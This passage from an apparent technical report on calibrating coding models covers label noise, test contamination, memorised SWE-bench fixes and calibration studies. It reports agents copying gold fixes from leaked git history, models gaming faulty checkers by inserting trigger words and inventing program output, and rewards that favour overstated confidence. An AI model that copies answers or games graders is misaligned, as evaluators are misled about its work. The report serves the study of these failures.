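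Discarding every timeout would create a different error, because some patches really do hang. Suppose 10 of the 52 failing patches in the first section's table contain endless loops. Discarding them raises the pass rate from 48% to 53% (48 of 90), and the model is never trained to predict that code which hangs will fail. Out-of-memory crashes pose the same problem. When Anthropic raised the memory limit to three times the recommended amount, crashes became much rarer but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were not going to solve the task anyway. Discarding all those crashes would mainly have removed correct failure labels.

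*iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial code such as chip designs, uses a narrower rule. The training program retries an attempt only if the error is on a fixed list of system faults, and it counts every other failure against the model. A timeout can't go on such a list without further evidence, since either the machine or the patch may have caused it.

When a submission times out, running the gold patch on the same machine under the same limits helps show whether the machine or the submitted code is the cause. If the gold patch also times out, the submission should get no label. If the gold patch finishes with plenty of time to spare and the submission times out again on a second machine, the submitted code is the cause. The failure is clearly fair if that code has an endless loop.

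Correct but slow code is harder to judge. Failing it is fair if the task asks for speed, if the old code was fast enough and the patch made it much slower, or if the model was given the time limit. Otherwise the time limit is a hidden requirement. Publishing limits is easy. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, lists 8 processors, 16 GB of memory, and 100 minutes each for the agent and the tests.

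Liu and colleagues kept one task that times out with or without a network connection, because they considered a slow test a property of the task. Keeping it does little harm in a benchmark, where every model loses the same point. But using its result as a training label would teach the model to predict failure on that task regardless of the code it had written.

### Which failures can a model see coming?

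A model can't predict a full disk or a crash that happens in one run in a thousand. If correct code fails 9.5% of the time by chance and wrong code never passes, the formula for label error gives 0.905*p* as the best estimate of the chance of passing, where *p* is the probability that the code is correct. A model should therefore report 86% when *p* is 95%, and never more than 90.5% for any patch. Faults that reverse results in both directions move the best estimate toward the middle. If they reverse 6.5% of all labels, as in the KAT-Coder system before its repair, the best estimate is 89% when *p* is 95% and 11% when *p* is 5%.

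*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) explains that random errors average out over training, so they do limited harm to coding skill. As shown earlier, they still shift the model's stated probabilities, but the same correction applies to every patch.

Even someone who can read a test often can't tell whether it is flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests that each exercise a whole application, and the code and the log together revealed the cause for only 42% of them. A model predicting hidden tests has neither, but it can still learn that certain kinds of project fail more often. Of the nine network-dependent tasks that Liu and colleagues excluded, eight come from Requests or Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. If such tasks stayed in a training set, a model could learn to expect failure whenever it worked on either project.

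Slow code and heavy dependencies are easier to foresee, because the model chooses them. One Terminal-Bench task requires a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing several large data-science packages. This works when memory limits are generous, but under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics with Python's standard library and avoid the problem.

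Suppose a patch that needs such packages has a 90% chance of being correct but a 60% chance of exceeding the memory of the training machine. The reward favours a stated probability of 36%, the chance that the patch is correct and also fits in memory. That estimate is too low for a user with a larger computer, who should be told 90%. Developers could reduce the problem by varying the limits between attempts and stating them in the task. Training would then reward the model for learning how its chances depend on the machine, and users could ask for an estimate that fits their own.

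## What if the model remembers the task's solution or tests?

A correct training label can still reward the wrong skill. Suppose a model recognises a SWE-bench task, writes the fix it remembers from the project's public history and gives it a 95% chance of passing. The code works, the tests pass and the model earns almost the full reward. But the model was confident because it recognised the task, and a user's new bug has no published fix for it to remember. This can happen with any task taken from a public project, because the task's solution, tests or discussion may be in the training data, a problem known as contamination.

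A model that recognises tasks can seem to be good at judging its code. Suppose a model remembers half of its tasks and passes 95% of those, but passes only 40% of the others. It can't tell good code from bad, so it estimates a 95% chance of passing when it recognises a task and 40% when it doesn't. Its calibration is perfect, and its AUROC over all the tasks is 0.81. Among the tasks it doesn't remember, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

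GRPO can strengthen this habit because it compares only attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts at a remembered task pass, those with the highest stated probabilities receive the highest rewards, so the update reinforces high confidence on tasks that look familiar. Hathidara's training also mainly improved the ranking of tasks. AUROC between tasks, measured early in each attempt, rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897 depending on the reward, and only the largest gain was statistically significant. Memory would produce the same pattern, though it may have played no part in those non-coding tasks.

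### OpenAI's memory probes

In February 2026, OpenAI described an automated search for memorised tasks. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out details. It could change the other model's instructions, rephrase its own questions and write the first words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. When the evidence was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. People reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

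All three models remembered some tasks. Given only the ID of a Django task about usernames, Gemini produced details of the task description, the corrected validation pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude named the file and method of an Astropy fix and quoted a deleted comment word for word. From a fragment of a description about logins without a username, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition the developers had added, including a check for a missing password, which the fragment didn't mention.

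A good programmer might guess a one-line fix but not its line numbers, so the probes show that the models had seen some of these tasks. They don't show how often a model passes only because it remembers the task, because OpenAI gives no overall rate and a questioner who has the answer may get the model to recall more than it would in ordinary work.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts split each issue into small pieces, reveal them one at a time to a model without access to the repository, and look for details in its answers that the prompt hadn't yet given. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and produced parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of memory, because a model that knows Django well can often name the right file without remembering the task.

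### When passing requires memory

The task django-14725 is to add a way to stop a group of web forms from creating new database records. Its tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue never mentions. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, information that appears in the release notes. It decided to implement the parameter and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This was one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved.

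Two equally skilled programming models might each have a 90% chance of writing code that does what this issue asks. One remembers the parameter's name, so its chance of passing the hidden tests is also 90%. The other has a 5% chance of guessing the name, so its chance is 4.5%. If both state 90% confidence, the first earns an average RLCR reward of 0.81 and the second −0.73. The training therefore rewards the first model's confidence and teaches the second to state 4.5% for code that probably works.

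The same thing can happen to one model on different tasks. About half the tasks in an unscreened training set may have tests that reject correct fixes, and the model will remember what some of those tests require. On those tasks, recognising the task predicts the label better than checking the code does. A model that learns to rely on recognition may rate sound work too low in an unfamiliar project, or rate poor work too high in a project that resembles a famous one.

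### Remembering the fix, remembering the tests and looking up the answer

A model that reproduces the gold patch from memory usually submits working code, so a high estimate is accurate both about whether the code passes the tests and about whether it works. But the example doesn't teach the model how to judge code it wrote itself.

Remembering the tests is worse than remembering the solution, because the model can write code that satisfies only those checks. An earlier section estimated that, on SWE-bench Verified, a wrong patch from a model that doesn't know the tests has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing. If the model knows exactly what the tests check, that chance can approach 100%, and the model then earns the most reward by stating nearly 100% confidence. The evidence rarely separates the two kinds of memory. Chen and colleagues count recall of the patch and recall of the tests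 together, and in the Django case GPT-5.2 recalled a feature and inferred that the tests would check it.

An agent can also find the answer while it works. The public SWE-bench Pro containers start from the code before the fix but still hold later commits (recorded changes), including the fix, which an agent can display with one `git show` command. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with and without this later history, leaving the working files unchanged.

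| Model | Pass rate with later history | Pass rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% |

Most of the other models' scores changed by about a point or less, so the effect depends on how an agent explores. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the history before editing, it solved 66.81% of the tasks, compared with 49.68% without the later commits.

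VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the company Datacurve had found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 taking the fix from the history in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Memorization seems to be a smaller problem on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's probes found fewer and milder cases on Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch.

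SWE-bench Multilingual had the same leak in its non-Python projects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate by 8 points and did not raise the rate of any of the eight models.

To close the leak, *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) erases commits as well as branches and tags, because deleting only the branches and tags leaves the commits in the database, where an agent can still open them. Even then, some fixes remain reachable in the older history that the agent is meant to see. CAIS hid the original history and blocked access to GitHub, but warns that stronger models may find other ways to reach the fix. Reading older commits is ordinary debugging, and *FrogNano* (2026) treats the commit's date as the best single sign of whether an agent read earlier history or the future fix.

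Agents also search for fixes during training. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that searched a project's history for the number of a pull request connected to the fix. Unlike recall from memory, a search appears in the log, so the training program can detect it and give the patch no reward, which removes the incentive to copy. The program should leave the self-assessment unlabelled, because changing the label to 0 would reward the model for predicting whether its search would be detected.

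### Telling memory from skill

One way to check for memorization is to withhold the code. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only an issue and the project's name and asked which file needed changing. According to the paper's chart, OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, 59% of mostly newer issues from the same projects and 55% of issues from other popular projects. (The text gives a higher range for the newer issues, but it is still below the Verified score.) The gap remained when they excluded issues that mention file paths or imports. However, developers move code around over time, so part of the drop on newer issues may reflect outdated knowledge of the project rather than memory of particular tasks.

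Chen and colleagues instead disguised the repositories. They renamed files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered and rewrote code around the fix, and rephrased the issue. Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rephrasing the issue alone lowered pass rates by at most 2 points.

To check whether the disguise itself makes tasks harder, they tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's pass rate was 17.27% with or without the disguise. This is only weak evidence that memory explains the drop on Verified, because the model solved only about 19 of the newer tasks, and a proportional drop would have been four or five tasks.

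Names also carry information that any programmer would use. *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) found that renaming the displayed file paths cut a Qwen model's success rate at finding the faulty file from 62% to 42%. Some of that drop probably comes from removing helpful names rather than from hiding a familiar task.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated which fixes each model had probably seen. They tested whether the model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. Excluding tasks whose fixes had probably been seen lowered the pass rates of the ten best submissions on SWE-bench Verified by 5% to 12% of their original values.

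Much of this drop may come from the remaining tasks being harder. The best submission's success rate fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, but 14% of the remaining tasks needed one to four hours of human work, compared with 8% before. Giving each difficulty level its original weight raises the 74.7% to 77.6%. On the one-to-four-hour tasks, all ten submissions' success rates fell by at least a fifth, but no more than 25 such tasks remained.

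A model may also have seen a fix without remembering it. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that the top submissions consistently failed although the models had probably seen the fix. In 16 of them, the models looked for the bug in the wrong place. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of public bugs in distributed systems, found no strong evidence of memorisation in 204 passing patches, 44 of which shared no line with the original fix. But a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently, so comparing patches with the original fix can miss memorisation.

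Wu and colleagues also found that the loss from removing seen tasks shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model, so newer models seem to rely less on memory to solve these tasks. This is weak evidence about self-assessment, because a model that could have solved a task without memory may still be confident only because it recognises the task.

### The same check for self-assessment

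An evaluator could compare a model's estimates on old public tasks with its estimates on tasks created after its training data ended. The two groups need to be equally difficult and have equally good tests. The model's pass rate is a poor measure of difficulty because memory raises it on the old tasks. Human estimates of how long each task takes would work better, as would the pass rate of an older model that had seen neither group.

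The evaluator should measure calibration and AUROC separately in each group. The recognition-only model from the start of this section would stay perfectly calibrated on new tasks, where its estimate and pass rate are both 40%, but its AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.5. A model that gives a 95% estimate for anything that looks like Django would instead be poorly calibrated on new Django tasks, with estimates far above its pass rate. The check also needs many tasks. If half the tasks in each group pass, the margin of error on the difference in AUROC is about 0.15 with 100 tasks per group and about 0.08 with 400.

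For a more direct test, the evaluator could show the model the same patch in the original repository and in a disguised copy with changed names, and ask each time for the probability that the patch is correct. The patch is equally good in both, so a much lower estimate for the disguised copy would suggest that recognizing the original had raised the model's estimate, although the loss of helpful names could also contribute.

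No published study appears to have run this check on code. The closest work, *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025), asked four models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were sure they could solve. It then swapped technical terms, changed the numbers by about 15% and translated the instructions into another language. GPT-4o called 79% of the altered problems infeasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet called 46% infeasible.

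Kale and Nadadur attribute this to confidence carried over from memorised problems. But they checked only a tenth of the alterations by hand, so some may have made the problems harder or incoherent. The scores also measure only whether a model thought it could answer, not whether it was right.

For questions based on a public life-expectancy table, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured calibration on the 4,188 of 8,261 answers whose reasoning showed no sign of recalling the table. The same filter could be applied to code, but it would miss cases where the model used its memory without mentioning it.

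### New and private tasks

Tasks that no model has seen would prevent the problem. OpenAI recommends benchmarks that experts write privately, but concedes that they take a lot of resources. When it withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it again called for tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

This is practical for measurement but hardly for training. If a developer needed ten hours to write and check one task, 10,000 tasks would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Training will probably have to rely on recent public tasks that programs collect automatically, with the later history removed. The model can start to remember even these tasks if training repeats them, so the tasks used to measure self-assessment must never appear in training.

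Measures that take less effort help less. *SWE Atlas* (2026) uses public code with task descriptions that experts wrote for the benchmark, and its own check found no verbatim copying. But Chen and colleagues found that rephrasing the issue made little difference, so a new description alone probably won't stop a model from recognising the code. *SWE Atlas* also notes that Anthropic left out tasks that showed signs of memorisation from its reported results for Claude Opus 4.7. A training program could do the same, though it would miss any memorisation that the screening didn't reveal.

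Benchmarks also go out of use quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists SWE-bench Pro as a component from May to June 2026, DeepSWE from June to October, and the first version of Cognition's FrontierCode from October to November, when a second version replaced it. Artificial Analysis doesn't say why it dropped DeepSWE, so contamination may explain only part of this turnover.

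The current FrontierCode tasks are unpublished, but they involve real open-source projects. The agents have internet access, so any attempt in which an agent looks up the original solution scores zero. The fix for a private task may already be public, and running a commercial model on the task reveals the task's text to the model's developer.

New tasks can also have unfair tests, and no model can remember the names those tests require. Replacing old tasks with new ones can therefore increase the false-negative rate unless someone checks the tests.

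## What do wrong labels do to a model trained on them?

Checking hidden tests takes a lot of work, and whether it is worth doing depends on how much harm wrong labels do. Several teams have measured this harm by training the same model on better and worse labels. They tested how well the trained models solve problems, but didn't ask the models how likely their solutions were to work. The experiments are still relevant to self-assessment because they show how wrong labels change a model and which ones have no effect.

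### Random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest case, in which the false-positive rate *a* and the false-negative rate *b* are the same for every program. The effect of GRPO then depends on *J*, the true-positive rate (the share of correct programs that pass, 1 − *b*) minus the false-positive rate, so *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*. The model improves if *J* is positive, drifts if *J* is zero, and gets worse if *J* is negative.

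Label errors multiply the learning signal for code by *J*, as explained earlier. In the running example (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.1 and 40% of attempts correct), *J* is 0.7. Correct attempts get an average GRPO score of +0.84, and wrong attempts get −0.56. If *J* is negative, wrong code passes more often than correct code and gets the higher average score.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped the true test results at random and trained the model five times at each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

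| False-positive rate *a* | False-negative rate *b* | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The two settings with *J* = 0.3 suggest that false positives do somewhat more harm than false negatives. The theory predicts that, as long as *J* is positive, noise only slows learning, and the model ends up as good as with perfect labels. The experiment doesn't confirm this, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 updates. If training includes a KL penalty, a common term that holds the model close to its starting point, Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts instead that a lower *J* leads to lower final performance.

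### Errors that affect a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether it matters which attempts an error affects. They used MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded the share of tests passed. They then flipped results in four ways:

- one test result of one attempt
- all the results of one attempt
- one test's results for every attempt in the group
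- every result in the group.

They drew new errors each time the model met a problem.

Flipping the labels of whole groups lowered an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score only slightly at rates up to 30%. The model scored 0.890 with correct labels. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups flipped, and lost 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%. At 40%, its best score fell by about 8 points. The small losses are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and all the scores come from the same 90 validation problems.

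The model tolerates group-wide errors because most of its updates are still correct. Flipping a whole group reverses every score in it, so at a 20% error rate the model gets four correct updates for each reversed one. On average, the update points the right way at 60% of its normal strength. An error in a single attempt changes the order within the group. At a 10% error rate, the Qwen model finished at about 0.88 with either kind of group-wide error, 0.863 with single attempts flipped and 0.852 with single test results flipped, compared with 0.884 with no flips. Three of the four error settings had only two runs each.

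Errors in hidden tests are seldom like these. A weak test passes the same wrong program every time the model writes it, and Plesner and colleagues state that their experiments don't cover such lasting errors. An outage that causes every attempt in a group to fail doesn't mislead the coding update.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* covers errors that depend on what the model writes. The researchers trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that had the right answers but also one planted fault. When the checker had no fault, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

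False negatives mostly delayed learning. One faulty checker rejected correct answers that contained a common marker for formulas. The models stopped using the marker and then learned nearly as much as they did with the faultless checker. Another checker rejected correct answers in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo began repeating certain words, which confused the language detector. Both then got better at arithmetic, even though the checker had at first rejected almost every correct answer.

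False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the models learned to give close answers. By about the fiftieth update, nearly every attempt earned the reward, and accuracy levelled off. Other checkers accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with the faultless checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can write "Certainly" and then calculate properly, but to get "python" into its answers, it began writing short programs and inventing their output.

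The outcome therefore depended on how often a model already produced the rewarded feature and on whether that feature tended to come with right or wrong answers. The error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. When the researchers halved the range of accepted answers, so that only guesses on one side of the true value passed, the initial error rate fell but the final accuracy was worse, because the models had learned to guess too high or too low.

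Using a faultless checker for one update in ten was enough to keep accuracy from levelling off, but preventing the collapse required using it for one in two. In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct answers.

A counterpart in coding would be a bad habit that helps code pass many weak test suites, such as catching every exception so that nothing crashes. A model could earn rewards for this habit on thousands of tasks.

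### Weak tests on short programs

Zhang, who is not part of the SWE-Gym team, studied naturally occurring label errors. MBPP's original tests are sparse, and a later project generated about 100 extra tests for each problem. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. The training was otherwise identical, and Zhang repeated the comparison five times.

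After 400 updates, Zhang graded both versions with extra tests on 292 new problems. The version trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 percentage points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), and both had improved by roughly two points. During training, however, reward had been 8.37 points higher under the original tests than under the extra tests.

To find out what kind of programs the extra reward had gone to, Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Of these, 47.6% were truly wrong. The interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster on certain problems. The rest failed for reasons such as a timeout, a test input that the problem rules out, or a mistake in the extra tests. In two other model families, 45% and 63% were truly wrong.

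The weak tests often rewarded wrong code, but coding skill hardly suffered. The models had made the same mistakes before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 recurring faults, the wrong output was at least as common among these programs as after training. Training also didn't make false positives more common. They made up about 15% of the rewarded programs both early on and at the end. Their share didn't grow in longer runs of 800 updates with the other two families, although the experiment could have missed a moderate rise for one of them.

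GRPO's scoring explains part of this. Suppose four of eight attempts pass and two of those four are wrong. The four passes each get a score of +1 and the failures each get −1. The update makes all four passing programs more likely and doesn't favor the two wrong ones. If every passing attempt is wrong, the update reinforces only wrong code. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups that had a pass.

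A small average effect can hide harm on particular problems. On 47 new problems whose original tests were known to be weak, the version trained on extra tests was ahead by 1.6 points. But this is weak evidence, because Zhang made the comparison only after seeing the data and one of the other families showed the opposite.

### Training on repaired tasks

MBPP problems take only a few lines of code, but the best evidence on repository tasks comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks. The original set was a sample of unmodified tasks. The audited set matched it in difficulty but left out or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. The filtered set replaced every task in the original set that the model had never solved with one it sometimes solved. The hardened set added tests to the audited set to catch wrong fixes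 that would otherwise pass. The table shows the success rates on tasks from other repositories, averaged over three runs.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Auditing the tasks raised scores by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 2.7 on the other. Some runs on the original tasks beat some runs on the audited tasks on each benchmark alone, but every audited-task run gained more than every original-task run on the average of the two.

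Filtering out the never-solved tasks, as many developers routinely do, gave no such gain. This result is less certain because one poor run pulls the average down. Without that run, training on the filtered set would do slightly better than training on the original set, but still worse than training on the audited one.

The filter fails because the tasks it discards, though they make up 40% of those with unfair tests, account for only 4% of the updates that unfair tests influence. As noted earlier, tasks the model never solves barely affect the coding update, so unfair tests do their damage on tasks the model sometimes solves. The original set had 85 sometimes-solved tasks with unfair tests, which supplied 19.5% of the groups that changed the model, and the filter keeps all of them.

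One of these 85 tasks asks for a warning when someone passes JSON text directly to a pandas function. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two used the developers' sentence and passed, and four failed only because of their wording. Under the scoring formula from the first section, the two passing attempts get about +1.7 each and the other six get about −0.6. The update favours reproducing the developers' sentence, which a model may well do from memory, over fixing the issue.

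Removing misleading groups may not explain the whole gain. The audited set also contains tasks with fair tests that the model had never solved. These supplied 6.9% of its useful groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. Zhang and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from removing bad labels and how much from adding hard tasks that the model could eventually solve.

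The new tests to catch false positives made no detectable difference to either score. They covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught a quarter of the false positives in a sample. On those 143 tasks, the training reward fell by about 13 points, but almost all of the drop came from stricter grading. Using the new tests to regrade patches from models that had never trained with them lowered the reward by nearly as much. In the two runs that allowed the comparison, models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than models trained without them.

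The benchmarks can't show whether hardening made the code better, because their own tests also pass wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues report that stronger tests did bring a gain in Liu and colleagues' Arctic-SWE experiments. The experiments were single runs, but they used 4,889 tasks whose tests Liu and colleagues had already found too loose.

### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about which error is worse. In arithmetic, false negatives only delayed learning, while false positives could ruin it. In SWE-Gym, removing false negatives helped, but catching false positives had no visible effect.

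Much of the difference comes from how consistent the errors are across problems. The arithmetic models could avoid every false negative by changing one habit. SWE-Gym tests may require a particular function name in one task and a particular error message in another, so no single habit satisfies them all. Similarly, one word triggered the planted false positives in every problem, whereas natural false positives come from many different mistakes, which give a model little to generalise from. On the MBPP problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different.

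Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also show that models differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. In one mathematics experiment, the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72%, compared with 76% on correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. In another mathematics experiment, the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, and the drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

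The length of training matters too. On a separate set of 100 development tasks, the SWE-Gym models stayed close together for the first 40 updates, so a shorter experiment would have found almost no difference. The models trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% after 80, while those trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. The fall suggests that unfair tests did more than slow learning, since a model that was only learning more slowly would have kept improving. In MBPP, by contrast, doubling the length of training revealed no new harm.

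The models that these teams trained on code have at most 9 billion parameters. A stronger model may find gaps in hidden tests that a weaker one misses, as in Rajan's attacks. The mild effect of natural false positives on small models is therefore weak evidence that such labels would be harmless in training a frontier model.

### From coding skill to self-assessment

None of the studies discussed here varied the quality of the labels and then measured the model's stated confidence. Zhang came closest by checking the probabilities that a model assigns to the words of its own programs, though these are not statements about whether the code works. Among programs of similar length, the probabilities barely separated genuine passes from false positives, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54. The untrained models did about as well. Zhang rewarded only the code, so nothing in the training encouraged the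 models to tell the two apart.

The effect of a self-assessment reward has to be calculated. This example uses the earlier group, in which two correct and two wrong programs pass and four wrong ones fail. It assumes the model judges its work well, stating 90% for correct programs and 10% for wrong ones. The table compares the GRPO scores under a reward for the code alone with those under RLCR, which rewards both the code and the stated probability.

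| Attempts | Stated probability | RLCR reward | Score, code reward only | Score, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, pass | 90% | 0.99 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| 2 wrong, pass | 10% | 0.19 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 4 wrong, fail | 10% | −0.01 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

The reward for code alone is the same for all four passes. The combined reward separates them, but by penalising the honest 10%. If the model had stated 90% for one of the two wrong programs that pass, that program would score +1.3, while the one with the honest 10% would score −0.4. The model can avoid the penalty by writing correct code, which is hard, or by stating 90% for wrong code that is likely to pass, which takes no programming skill. So false positives that barely affect coding skill can still teach a model to call wrong code correct.

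Random label errors can also distort a model's stated probabilities while barely reducing its coding skill. Plesner and colleagues' Qwen model lost less than a point of coding skill when labels were flipped in 20% of the groups. If each label were pass or fail, the same error rate would lower the best probability to state for an almost certainly correct program from 95% to 77%.

Some measures that don't improve coding skill should therefore still improve self-assessment. One is dropping never-solved tasks. Of the 77 such tasks in the original SWE-Gym set, 57 had unfair tests, which would teach the model to doubt correct patches. But this filter also removes hard tasks with fair tests, which could teach the model when it is likely to fail.

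The hardened SWE-Gym tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the earlier tests on the tasks they covered, and both families of reviewing models agreed that 96% of the rejected patches were wrong. The new tests changed the labels but hardly changed the code that the models wrote. A self-assessment reward would have used the corrected labels directly, and the best average estimate on those tasks would have dropped by about 13 points.

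The standard GRPO formula can make matters worse. Suppose that 90% of patches pass on some kind of task, and that each attempt states either 85% or 95%. After a pass, the reward for stating 95% is 0.02 higher than for stating 85%. After a failure, it is 0.18 lower. Nine passes therefore push the estimate up as much as one failure pushes it down, which keeps the average at 90%. But when all the attempts in a group have the same label, their rewards differ only because of the stated probabilities, and dividing by the standard deviation makes every push the same size. The nine upward pushes then outweigh the one downward push, and the estimate climbs towards 100%.

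On thinly tested tasks, the few labels that correctly mark a patch as wrong would lose much of their influence in this way. The effect is weaker in groups with both passes and failures, because the labels account for most of the spread in rewards there. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

Zhang's MBPP design could test these predictions if both versions of the model also stated a probability and earned the combined reward. False positives made up 8.8% of all attempts under the original tests, and about half of those false positives were truly wrong. A model that couldn't recognise weak tests should therefore overstate its chances by about 4 percentage points on average, which a small experiment could easily miss. If the model could recognise weak tests, it would be most overconfident on the 77 training problems where the extra tests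 had shown the original tests to be weak. On those problems, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others.

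## How well do models predict whether their code works?

In the MBPP example, thin tests would make a model overconfident by about 4 percentage points on average. Models untrained in self-assessment are often much further off. Kaddour and colleagues found that three models' predicted success rates differed from their patches' actual pass rates by 34 to 55 points.

They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks involve changing 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. This agent could read the repository but couldn't change files or run code. It gave an estimate at several points:

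- before the work, from the issue and the repository
- during the work, from the record of the coding agent's steps so far
- after the work, from the issue and the finished patch.

In a variant of the last case, the agent was instructed to search for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

| Time of estimate | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
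|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, with a bug search | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| *Patches that passed the tests* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

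The agents that reviewed finished patches had Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, where lower is better. Their estimates were worse than giving the overall pass rate for every patch, which would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

All the estimates were weak at separating successes from failures. The AUROC figures are also imprecise, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes; the 95% interval for GPT's 0.58 runs from 0.46 to 0.70. For all three models, the estimate made before the work discriminated slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards, although none of these differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on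 an exact name inside the Chromium browser engine that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent found the logic of the finished patch sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

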